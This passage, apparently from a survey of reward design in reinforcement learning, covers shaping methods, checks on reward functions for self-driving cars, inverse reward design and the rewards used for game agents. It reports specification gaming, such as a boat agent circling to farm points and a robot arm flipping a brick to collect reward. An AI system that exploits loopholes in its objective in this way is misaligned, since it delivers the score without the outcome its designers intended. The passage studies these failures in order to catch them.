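*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) argues that designers should worry less about keeping the best policy unchanged, because in practice people add hints to get a better policy than they would without them. The paper's method, HEPO, lets hints influence the final behaviour but requires the policy to do at least as well on the task as one trained on the hints alone.

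HEPO trains two policies at the same time. The first maximises only the hint reward and serves as the standard to beat. The second, which is the one people would use, maximises

(1 + α) × task reward + hint reward

The number α (alpha) starts at zero and can't be negative. It rises when the second policy does worse on the task than the first, making the task reward count for more, and falls when the second policy does better. This works like the adjustable penalty λ in constrained learning, except that the limit is another policy's performance. Each policy collects half the trajectories and both learn from all of them, so HEPO needs no more data than ordinary PPO.

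Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated tasks, nine from the Isaac Gym collection and 20 that require two robotic hands. The task reward measured progress or tracking accuracy for moving robots, while for manipulation it was 1 for success and 0 for failure. The hint rewards came with the benchmarks, and experts had already tuned them heavily. Lee and colleagues ran each method five times on each task.

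Training on the task reward alone generally did worse than training on the hints alone. Adding the two with equal weight did slightly worse than the hints alone, and potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone. HEPO had the highest typical score, but its advantage over well-tuned rewards was modest. A run with HEPO had a 62% chance of beating a run with only the hints.

The advantage was much larger when the hints came from people with less practice. Lee and colleagues asked twelve graduate students, with varying experience of machine learning and robotics, to write a reward for a robot arm opening a cabinet. The students had a short time for the usual trial and error. Half of them used PPO and half used HEPO, so that the rewards as a group would not suit only one algorithm. The researchers then trained both algorithms on all twelve final rewards and scored the results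 on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and PPO with the benchmark's expert-written reward gets 1.

Averaged over the middle half of the runs, PPO scored 0.44 with the students' rewards and HEPO scored 0.94, close to the expert standard. HEPO was clearly better on nine of the twelve rewards. Two students got the sign of the distance term wrong, which rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. Others had the right terms but different weights. One gave the action penalty a weight of 1 instead of the expert's 7.5.

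Part of the gap between 0.44 and 0.94 probably comes from the extra information HEPO received rather than from the minimum standard. HEPO's main policy received both the task reward and the student's reward, while PPO received only the student's. Lee and colleagues don't report a run that simply added the task reward to the students' rewards. Such a run would have separated the two effects.

The standard is also very low when the hints are bad. If a hint rewards the arm for backing away, the policy trained on it never opens the cabinet, and any other policy does at least as well. Then α stays near zero and HEPO trains on little more than the plain sum of the two rewards. Better hints still led to better results, with a correlation of 0.9 between the scores of PPO and HEPO across the twelve rewards. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that HEPO is not guaranteed to reach the best policy for the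 task.

### Does the guarantee fail in practice?

In the cabinet study, potential-based shaping scored 0.00. Lee and colleagues conclude from the 29-task results that the guarantee of an unchanged best policy "rarely holds in practice", but their experiments show only that this form of shaping failed to speed up learning enough to be useful. A training run that stops early with a poor policy doesn't show that the best possible policy has changed.

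The choice of potential may explain much of the failure. Lee and colleagues used the value of each existing hint reward as the potential, but experts had designed those rewards for the agent to collect at every step. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a comparison on a simulated humanoid, explains that a direct reward rewards the agent for the current value of a measure, while the potential-based form rewards it for improving that value.

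For example, a walking robot at the right speed has a tracking score of 1 on every step. If that score becomes the potential, the robot earns about 1 in total for getting up to speed and then loses 0.01 on each step at that speed, so the hint no longer gives a steady reward for walking well. Several of the benchmark rewards also include penalties on actions, but the theorem assumes a potential that depends only on the state, so the guarantee may not cover every version of this baseline.

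So the benchmark result is a good reason not to expect faster learning from converting an old dense reward into a potential. It provides little evidence about a potential designed to measure progress, such as the length of the shortest path through the gap in the lava.

### Better potentials

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) tried to learn such a potential. They showed pairs of images from a simulated robot arm to a vision-language model, a trained model that takes both images and text, and asked it which image was closer to the goal. They used the answers to train a network to score single images, and used the score as the potential. They capped the potential at 0.9, below the success reward of 1, so that the agent would still gain by finishing if success ended the trajectory.

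The arm learned faster than with the success reward alone on all five tasks where the model's answers were better than chance. On the button-pressing task, it also learned faster than with the hand-written dense reward, although only 59% of the model's answers were right. Adding a similar learned score directly to the success reward interfered with learning on three of the five tasks.

Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with a labeller whose accuracy they could set. Even when every answer was wrong, the arm eventually learned to open a door, though it started more slowly. This fits the theorem, because the bad hints didn't change the goal. All of these tests were in simulation.

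Hints based on camera images can be poor, because an image shows only part of the state and may miss the cup, but they still cancel. The sum telescopes whatever the potential is based on, provided each image's score is added on arrival, subtracted on departure and set to zero at the end. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which also uses an image-based model as a potential on top of a success reward, warns that the guarantee does not apply because images show only part of the state, but that seems too cautious.

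Results on robot tasks are mixed. In *MAPL* (2026), which trains simulated walking robots, rewarding changes in potential helped with the project's own learned reward, but with two other learned rewards it often made training unstable or caused it to level off early. *Beyond Pixels* (2026), on manipulation with real robots, describes how the potential collapses when an arm drops an object just before the end, even though the arm is in a state very close to success. The project therefore records which milestones the arm has reached and includes them in the potential, so that one slip does not erase the signal of overall progress.

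The 1999 converse assumes that the designer knows nothing about the environment, so a designer who does know something is not restricted to potentials. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) train a classifier to tell successful trajectories from failed ones. They then reward actions that resemble those in the successes and penalise actions that resemble those in the failures. They prove that if the same action in the same state always has the same result, any policy that maximises this combined reward also maximises success.

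Real robots don't meet that condition exactly, and the proof also assumes that the agent counts visits to each state instead of using a classifier. The method still worked on real robot arms. It made further training about twice as fast for one large pretrained model that could already control a robot capably. In some tasks, the robot learned with this method after learning nothing from the success reward alone.

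## How do hand-written rewards fail, and how can the failure be caught?

Potential-based hints protect the goal that the designer wrote down, but that goal may itself be wrong. Hand-written rewards fail in four main ways:

- They leave out an outcome. If a self-driving car earns reward for progress and loses it for collisions, nothing discourages it from braking so hard that the passengers feel sick.
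- They set the wrong trade-off. The reward covers everything people care about, but its weights make a bad exchange worthwhile, such as a much higher risk of crashing for a slightly faster trip.
- They contain a loophole, which is a way to collect reward without doing what the designer meant. The bicycle that rode in circles had found one. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming.
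- They work only in the situations the designer tried. Some of the Hungry Thirsty rewards, for example, were valid only when the food and water were close together.

The same mistake can fit more than one of these descriptions, but each description calls for a different check. Watching a trained policy exposes most loopholes, because the behaviour looks odd. Watching is a poor way to find a wrong trade-off about rare events, and it can't reveal a failure in a situation that never came up.

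### The brick that the robot turned over

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The arm learned nothing when the only reward was for stacking, so the team added smaller rewards for the earlier stages. In the published version, the arm gets 0.125 when its fingers are around the first brick, 0.25 when that brick is at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 when the bricks are stacked. Two more terms reward it for getting closer to the first brick and then to the stacking position.

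The 0.25 was meant to reward grasping, but it depended only on the brick's height. According to the paper, the brick can be 3 cm up only if the arm is holding it, but whether that is true depends on where on the brick the designer measures the height. The team once used the wrong point, and the arm learned to flip the brick over instead of picking it up.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna identifies the reference point as the brick's bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick is upside down. The article describes the reward as growing with the height of that face, but Krakovna corrected this in a comment, saying that the arm got a fixed reward once the face was above 3 cm. That explains why the arm flipped the brick but didn't lift it, since lifting would have earned nothing extra.

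Reliable stacking probably earned more than flipping, even under the flawed reward. At 0.25 per step, the grasp reward adds up to at most 37.5 over an attempt, while policies that stacked reliably had returns above 100. But flipping was much easier to discover, so a designer can't rule out loopholes by confirming that the finished task has the highest return.

The team ran into two other failures. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible, because the reward ignored how the arm held it. In the other, the arm kept holding the brick, because stacking it meant losing the grasp reward before the stacking reward began. Policies trained after these fixes stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 attempts.

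Popov and colleagues also avoided the intermediate rewards by starting each attempt at a random point along a successful run. The arm then learned the whole task from the stacking reward alone.

### Eight checks and nineteen driving papers

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for a reward function, most of which require no training. They applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, nearly all of them tested in simulation. They studied ten of the papers in detail, and nine of those gave enough information to calculate returns for a crash.

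| Check | What the designer looks for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Order of preference | Two trajectories that people would rank the other way round | 7 of 9 gave a crash a higher return than staying parked |
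| Risk tolerance | A gamble that pays off under the reward but that people would refuse | 9 of 9 tolerated more crashes than a drunk teenager causes |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained policies that the reward encourages | No blatant cases, one mild one |
| Missing outcomes | Things people care about that no term measures | 10 of 10 lacked at least one |
| Redundant outcomes | Two terms that measure the same thing | No count |
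| Trial-and-error design | A reward adjusted until one algorithm behaved well | 8 of the 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | No stated discount factor, time step or termination conditions | 9 of 10 |

Failing any of the first five checks means that the reward has a flaw. Knox and colleagues treat the other three as warnings.

The shaping terms included penalties for changing lanes, for straying from the centre of the lane and for steering at all, as well as a bonus for overtaking. Each describes how a good driver usually behaves but can discourage good driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, can keep a car beside an erratic driver. None of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail came with a separate statement of the true goal or any discussion of whether the shaping was safe. Only one team discussed the harm, which appears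 in the table as the mild loophole. Its racing car stuck to the middle of the track, as the reward encouraged, and so missed the fastest line.

To test for a suspected loophole, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a trajectory that contains the bad behaviour, editing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

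The result for missing outcomes is the most subjective, because Knox and colleagues judged the rewards against their own list of outcomes, which includes progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. They also show that an outcome can be hard to measure even when the designer includes it. Suppose a taxi's reward is proportional to the share of the route it completes. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway then scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second.

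To test how rewards rank outcomes, they compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking place. One reward gave 5 every tenth of a second for driving at 5 metres per second and subtracted 10 for a collision, so a crash cancelled out 0.2 seconds of driving. They calculated a return of about 600 for crashing halfway and −50 for staying parked.

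The best policy under that reward still avoids collisions when it can, because completing the trip had a return of 1,225. The wrong order matters when the car can't be sure of arriving, because the reward then favours setting off however dangerous the trip is. The calculations required guesses, such as a route length of 1 km where a paper gave none, and one of the seven failing rewards came from a racing video game. But most of the gaps are so large that other reasonable guesses would be unlikely to reverse them.

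### How many arrivals is a crash worth?

A reward function can score a guaranteed crash below staying parked and still encourage reckless driving, because a car that sets off usually arrives. The risk test is to calculate the crash probability at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return.

Suppose the car gets +100 for arriving, −100 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. If it crashes on a fraction q of its trips, the expected return from driving is

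100 × (1 − q) − 100 × q = 100 − 200q

This is zero when q is 0.5. Under this reward, a car that crashes on 49 trips out of 100 should still drive.

To make the tie fall at an acceptable crash rate, the designer has to solve for the penalty C:

100 × (1 − q) = C × q, so C = 100 × (1 − q) / q

The penalty must therefore be 100 times the number of successful trips that people would accept per crash. Crash-rate estimates by Knox and colleagues imply roughly one police-reported collision per 75,000 km for sober American drivers aged 16 and 17, and one per 2,000 km for drunk drivers of the same age. For 10 km trips, the penalties are as follows.

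| Crash rate at which driving and parking tie | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 trip in 2 | 100 |
| About 1 in 200, like a drunk teenager | about 20,000 |
| About 1 in 7,500, like a sober teenager | about 750,000 |

Of the nine driving rewards, the strictest reached the tie at one collision per 1.02 km, about 2,000 times the drunk teenager's crash rate, and the second strictest at one per 0.11 km. The other seven had already failed by ranking a crash above staying parked.

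The comparison with teenagers is rough, because the human figures count police-reported collisions on ordinary roads. The strictest reward was for a simulated car that drove 40 metres through a crowd at about walking pace, where contact is more likely per kilometre and usually less serious. That difference could account for part of the gap, but probably not the full factor of 2,000.

The result also depends on how much the car loses by staying parked. The strictest reward subtracts 0.1 for every tenth of a second, and Knox and colleagues assume that a parked car receives this penalty for 120 seconds, so its return is −120. A successful trip returns −31 and a crash about −2,342. (Their appendix prints −516 for the crash, but the reward formula gives −2,342, which reproduces their result of 1.02 km per collision.) If the parked car were penalized for only 60 seconds, driving and parking would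 tie at about 3.2 km per collision, so a designer could make the car about three times as cautious just by halving the time limit.

The size of the crash penalty also affects how the car drives. With a penalty of 100, one extra crash in every 100 trips lowers the average return by 2. If the car also loses 0.1 per second, arriving 30 seconds sooner raises the return by 3, so the faster policy earns a higher return despite the extra crashes.

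Knox and colleagues suggest pricing every outcome in money, so designers can take weights from existing estimates instead of adjusting them by hand. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. If a passenger would pay $20 for a trip, the penalty for a death should equal the reward for 580,000 completed trips. Knox and colleagues have not built a complete reward this way, and some outcomes, such as a passenger's fear when the car brakes late, have no obvious price.

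### The objection that the car will never move

A crash penalty of 750,000 may stop the car from learning at all. Early in training, the car might crash on one trip in ten. Its expected return from driving is then about −75,000, so staying parked is better under this reward. But a parked car gets no practice, which is a reason to choose a smaller penalty.

Knox and colleagues reply that a collision penalty small enough to keep a beginner driving is too small for a skilled driver, so it would have to grow as the car improved. But the reward function defines the task, and what people want from a car doesn't depend on how well it currently drives. They recommend setting the true penalty at the level people would accept and solving the learning problem separately. The designer can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start training with a small collision penalty and raise it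 to its true value, treating the temporary reduction as a form of shaping. Once the penalty reaches full strength, the best policy is the one the true reward defines.

The argument is sound as a way to define the task, but Knox and colleagues did not test whether a car can learn this way, which they leave to future work. Raising penalties gradually has worked for humanoid robots, though with far smaller penalties. A rare, enormous penalty also makes returns very noisy. At one crash per 7,500 trips, most batches of 1,000 trips contain no crashes, and a single crash lowers a batch's average return by 750, several times the reward for arriving. With a limit on the crash rate, the designer would not have to choose a penalty, but the algorithm would still have to estimate the rate of a very rare event.

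### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer can only check a reward in the situations they think of. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose a safeguard for situations the designer didn't consider. The robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind when writing it.

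In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferably on dirt paths rather than grass. The designer writes a reward that works on maps with dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the reward doesn't penalise because the designer never thought of it. If the robot optimises the reward as written, it drives straight through the lava.

Inverse reward design starts from a model of the designer. It assumes that people tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they are considering:

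probability of writing a reward ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour it produces in those situations)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β (beta) sets how skilled the robot assumes the designer is. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer from the written reward how probable each possible true reward is.

Suppose the written reward is −1 for each square of dirt and 0 for each square of lava. The robot can cross 4 squares of lava or go around on 10 squares of dirt. The true value of lava might be 0, −1 or −20. The designer's maps had no lava, so the robot would behave the same way on them in all three cases, and the written reward is equally good evidence for each value. Going around always returns −10, while crossing returns 0 if the true value is 0 and −80 if it is −20. A robot that chooses the route with the best worst case therefore goes around.

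One way to be cautious is to choose the option with the best worst case. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also describes comparing each state's reward with that of a familiar reference point.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small simulated maps, where it did substantially better than following the written reward literally. In one test, two sensors had always given matching readings for targets, and the written reward used only one of them. On the new map, some squares registered as a target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The robot that followed the reward literally went to those squares, while the robot using the method went to a target that both sensors recognised. In harder versions, the designer had no lava detector, and the robot had to detect from its raw readings that the terrain was unfamiliar.

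The drawback is that the robot is just as cautious about unfamiliar things that are harmless. It would go around a new strip of asphalt for the same reason it goes around lava. The method also doesn't help with a hazard that looks exactly like dirt to the robot's sensors.

### Designing for one environment at a time

The same idea can make rewards easier to write. A designer with five test environments usually looks for one set of weights that works in all of them, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment, then combines them.

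Averaging the weights would go wrong. Suppose an arm works in one room with a vase and no person, and in another with a person and no vase. The designer might set the penalty for being close to the vase at 4 in the first room and leave it at 0 in the second. The average is 2, which may be too low. The method instead infers which true rewards would make the arm's behaviour good in both rooms. The 0 from the second room doesn't affect the result, because any penalty for the vase gives the same behaviour there.

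Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people on grid maps and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to keep a suitable distance from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Everyone used sliders to set the weights, both separately for each environment and jointly for all of them. Across the two studies, designing separately took 51.4% less time than designing jointly and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. Regret is the gap between the true return of the robot's behaviour and the best return possible.

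Some of that improvement could have come from the inference rather than the separate design. The researchers therefore applied the same inference to the jointly designed rewards, and separate design still had lower regret.

In follow-up studies with grid maps, the method worked best when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types per environment, or all five, it did about as well as joint design. The time saving was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, although regret remained lower.

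The participants were online workers, not robot engineers. They also saw the path they were supposed to produce, whereas real designers have to decide for themselves what good behaviour looks like. Separate design also doesn't help anyone choose the environments, so it won't reveal that a situation is missing from the set.

### Searching for edge cases

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have a program choose the next environment in which to test the reward. After the designer writes a reward, the program works out which true rewards are plausible, then searches a large collection of simulated environments for one where the designer's answer would narrow down the possibilities most. For example, asking about a traffic situation rules out many rewards if half of the plausible ones make a car brake and half make it overtake, but none if they all make it brake. The designer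 watches the car in the proposed environment and revises the reward, and the program searches again.

They tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones, using a six-term reward. With simulated designers, whose true reward was known, the method reduced regret faster than choosing environments at random or picking the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In one, the current reward led to a crash on a nearly empty road with just two other cars.

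He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. Nobody knew the experts' true rewards, so the researchers counted seven kinds of violation in new environments, including collisions, speeding, harsh control and leaving the road. Rewards designed with the proposed environments led to the fewest violations on average.

In several of the cases that experts rated worst, the car broke none of these seven rules, so a simpler tool that searched only for environments where the car breaks a rule would not find them. In some of these cases, the car narrowly missed another vehicle, and no rule covered near misses.

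The search covers only what the simulator can produce. If the simulator never generates a flooded road, the designer will never be shown one, whereas inverse reward design makes the robot cautious when it encounters one. The method also needs a lot of computation. Each proposal compared 500 possible rewards in 64 candidate environments, which meant solving 32,000 planning problems. This took only four minutes because the simulated car's movements were easy to plan. If each problem needed a reinforcement learning run, even one as short as the 15-minute humanoid training, doing them one after another would take 11 months. He and Dragan leave open how to combine their method efficiently with reinforcement learning.

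### Scoring a reward against human rankings

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which helped practitioners choose between rewards for Hungry Thirsty, turns the check on the order of preference into a score. It compares a person's ranking of some trajectories with their ranking by return. If there are no ties, the score is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

It ranges from −1 to 1, and the full formula adds a correction for ties.

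Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with a driving reward that gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The fourth option is a car that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked under this reward, but most people would rank it below. The two rankings match on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

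Without the gamble, the reward ranks the three remaining outcomes correctly and gets a perfect score of 1. Yet it still favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. A high score is therefore only as reliable as the set of trajectories used to compute it. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including very different behaviour, for instance from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 trajectories closely matched scores from 1,200, but a task with rare accidents would probably need more careful selection. The score also counts every pair equally, so a disagreement about a crash lowers it no more than a disagreement about a slightly slow trip.

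In tasks without an end point, a designer can add potential-based hints to a reward without changing its score, provided the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

Practitioners in the Hungry Thirsty study rated the work as less demanding when they had the score (1.96 instead of 3.19 on a seven-point scale). They also took about half as long (334 seconds instead of 661), although this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. These times don't include ranking the trajectories. The researchers generated the ranking from the task metric, so it was more consistent than a person's would be.

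In the later lunar lander study, one of the researchers watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each. Participants who saw the score reported about 30% less mental workload than those who didn't, but they still needed dozens of adjustments. Muslimani and colleagues therefore turned a smoothed version of the score into a training objective, so that a program could learn the reward directly from the human choices. On three simulated tasks, including the lander, the learned rewards matched or outperformed those from the standard method of learning from preferences.

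## Why is success easy to score in games and simulators?

Every check on a reward function depends on being able to tell good trajectories from bad ones. In chess that takes no judgement, because a short program can apply the rules to the final position and work out who won. Five properties make scoring this easy in games and simulators:

- The rules define the result.
- The program that runs the task holds its full state, including anything the player can't see.
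- The check is exact and takes almost no computing time.
- Restarting after a failure costs nothing.
- The score is the same whoever works it out.

### Chess and Go

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, had all five when they trained AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. AlphaZero was rewarded only at the end of each game, with −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win, and got nothing for capturing pieces. Stockfish, a champion chess program of the time, judged positions by features that people had chosen and partly tuned by hand, such as piece values and king safety. AlphaZero started from random moves, overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, and lost none of the 100 games in their final match.

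AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training, about 1,360 a second, on thousands of specialised processors. Nobody had to score the games or reset the board.

A single reward at the end can teach a beginner here because the opponent is equally bad. Whenever a game between two players moving at random has a winner, one side earns +1 and the other −1, so the algorithm has successes to compare with failures from the start. By contrast, the arm with the cup would succeed only once in 3.2 million random attempts.

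The rules still leave the designer a few decisions. Scoring a draw as 0 makes a guaranteed draw worth the same as an even chance of winning or losing. A designer who cared only about winning would score a draw as a loss. Silver and colleagues also cut off chess and shogi games that ran too long and counted them as draws.

### Atari games

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presents software that runs games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 console, on a modern computer and turns them into reinforcement learning tasks. The reward at each step is usually the change in the game's score. The software can run 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times normal speed, and can save a game at any point and return to it later.

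For each game, someone first has to write code that extracts the score from the console's memory and identifies when the game has ended, according to *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014). Every research group can then use the same rewards. According to the same paper, games for newer consoles have moved away from scores.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on seven of these games. The agents saw only the screen, as a human player would, but their reward came from the exact score. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) reports that the highest possible score is 10 in Surround and 89 million in Video Pinball. To use the same training settings for every game, Mnih and colleagues replaced every gain with +1 and every loss with −1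 during training, which is known as clipping.

The drawback of clipping, as *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out, is that the agent can't tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. If a game gives 10 points for a small ship and 1,000 for a mothership, two small ships are worth more than the mothership after clipping. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) replaced clipping with automatic rescaling and compared the two. In one game, the agent with clipped rewards shot at anything that moved and ignored the mothership, which was safer and scored more points in the long run. Across 57 games, the agent with rescaled rewards did at least as well as the clipped version on 32.

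Some researchers still train on clipped rewards. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) does this but reports raw game scores, so its training reward differs from the task metric even though the game displays that metric.

The rule for when a game ends matters too. In Tennis, an agent can make a game last forever by refusing to serve, so Bellemare and colleagues' software can end a game after a set number of frames. In their first tests, doing nothing scored better than every learning method they tried on Tennis and two other games, because an agent that refuses to play loses no points. Researchers have also disagreed about whether a training episode should end when the agent loses a life or only when the game is over. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) recommends waiting until the game is over, partly because this requires less knowledge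 of each game.

### Exact scoring doesn't make a game easy to learn

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes compete to destroy the main building in each other's base. The result is as clear as in chess, but a game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 time steps. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions in April 2019. They wanted it to win, but they rewarded it for 21 things, which they chose at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game.

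| Event | Reward | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 5 | team |
| Damage to the ancient | 5 × share of its health | team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25, 3 or 4.5, depending on the tower | team |
| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 | team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives its owner | 5 | team |
| Unlocking the strongest computer-controlled troops | 4 | team |
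| Death of the courier, which carries items | −2 | team |
| Death of a hero | −1 | hero |
| Change in health | 2 × share of maximum | hero |
| Change in mana, which powers spells | 0.75 × share of maximum | hero |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | hero |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | hero |
| Spending gold | 0.0006 per unit | hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | hero |
| Landing the killing blow on a minor unit | −0.16 | hero |
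| Killing a friendly unit to deny the enemy its reward | 0.15 | hero |
| Being in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 per second | hero |

Killing an enemy carries a penalty of 0.6 because a kill also brings gold and experience, and the team thought the total reward would otherwise be too high. If a kill brings 200 of each, the gold is worth 1.2 and the experience 0.4, so the penalty reduces the total from 1.6 to 1.

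Berner and colleagues multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Heroes grow much stronger during a game, so without this correction the late game would have produced most of the reward and dominated learning. The correction also affects how destroying a barracks compares with winning. The barracks has a base reward of 6 and winning has a fixed reward of 5, but after 40 minutes the barracks is worth only 6 × 0.6⁴ = 0.78.

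They also subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward. If both teams collect gold at the same rate and do nothing else, the net reward is zero.

The team made only minor adjustments to the weights in ten months of training, some of them when a new version of the game came out. At one stage, all five heroes stuck together on one of the three paths between the bases, which brought quick gains but gave up the resources on the other two. The team tried to stop this by adding the penalty for being in the wrong part of the map, but a later test showed that the penalty had made little difference.

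The larger changes were to how the rewards spread across teammates and over time. A setting called team spirit, τ (tau), mixes each hero's own reward with the team average:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

Suppose one hero earns 1 and the other four earn nothing. If τ is 0.3, that hero receives 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06, but if τ is 1, all five receive 0.2. Berner and colleagues raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. A low τ makes it easier for each hero to learn what its own actions achieved, while a τ of 1 rewards whatever is best for the team.

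They also raised the discount factor, which lengthened the horizon from 60 seconds to 840. The horizon is the time it takes for a reward to shrink to about 37% of its value. With a 60-second horizon, a win 20 minutes away counts for about two billionths of its value, so early in training the agent was learning almost entirely from the smaller rewards. With an 840-second horizon, the same win counts for 24%. A second system, trained from scratch, reached the same skill with a horizon of 360 seconds and a τ of 0.8, so the final increases may have been unnecessary.

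Berner and colleagues ran a small test of what the hand-set rewards contributed, using a reward only for the final result and a horizon of one hour. They expected little, but the agent learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. It reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 105 for that program and 254 for the system that beat the champions. It learned much more slowly than an agent with the full reward, and they didn't continue the run to see how much more it would improve.

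Hand-set rewards can also fail to reflect an improvement. A member of the team accidentally found that setting 128 of the network's numbers to zero raised its win rate to about 55% against the unmodified version. The total hand-set reward barely changed, which may be why training had never produced the improvement. The team could detect it because wins in Dota 2 are easy to count.

*Gym-μRTS* (2021), a simpler strategy game for research, uses a similar reward. It gives 10 for winning and 4 for each combat unit produced, so an agent that builds three units earns more from them than from winning. The researchers avoided a much larger reward for winning because, anecdotally, large rewards can make learning worse. They recorded wins and losses separately, which shows whether an agent is winning or only building units.

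### When the score isn't the task

Using a game's own score avoids setting reward weights by hand, but someone still chose the game's point values. Machado and colleagues warn that in some Atari games an agent can get the highest score by repeatedly collecting small rewards and ignoring what people would consider the main goal.

The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the route. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned to maximise this score, which they had assumed would reflect how well it raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

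DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, as happened with the bicycle that rode in circles. The points work for people because people already know they are in a race. The score was exact, easy to compute and the same for everyone, but these properties did not prevent the problem. They did make it easy to fix, because the game's program has to track each boat's position, and a designer with access to that information could reward progress around the course.

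### Sportsmanship in a racing game

In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) trained an agent called GT Sophy to play Gran Turismo, a realistic racing game. They rewarded it for its speed around the track and penalized it for leaving the track, hitting a wall or losing grip. Within a day or two, it was faster than 95% of the human players in their data.

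Rewarding progress alone didn't teach the agent to win races. It could earn plenty of reward by following a fast opponent, without the risk of overtaking. The team added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing it, so the agent earned no extra reward by dropping back and overtaking again.

Racing drivers are also expected to be sporting, which the game's data doesn't measure. After a collision, human judges called stewards decide who deserves a penalty. They accept some contact and consider context, such as how the contact affected the cars involved. The game gave the agent an exact signal when two cars touched, but no information about who was to blame.

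Wurman and colleagues tried several rules that assigned blame for a collision based on its circumstances. As the rules became more precise, stewards and test drivers judged the policies trained with them much too aggressive. For the final races, the team penalised the agent for every collision, even those another car caused, and added extra penalties for collisions that stewards would probably consider unacceptable. When the team removed parts of these penalties in later tests, the agent became notably more aggressive.

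The agent's driving style also depended on its opponents in training. It became too aggressive when it raced only against the game's slower built-in drivers, and less competitive when its opponents were aggressive. The team chose a mixture of opponents, and the agent later beat four of the world's best Gran Turismo players. But the team needed people to judge whether it was driving fairly.

Practice in Gran Turismo is also slower than in most games because the game runs only in real time. The agent's 45,000 hours of driving took more than nine days, with 10 to 20 PlayStations running up to 20 cars each.

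### Simulated robots

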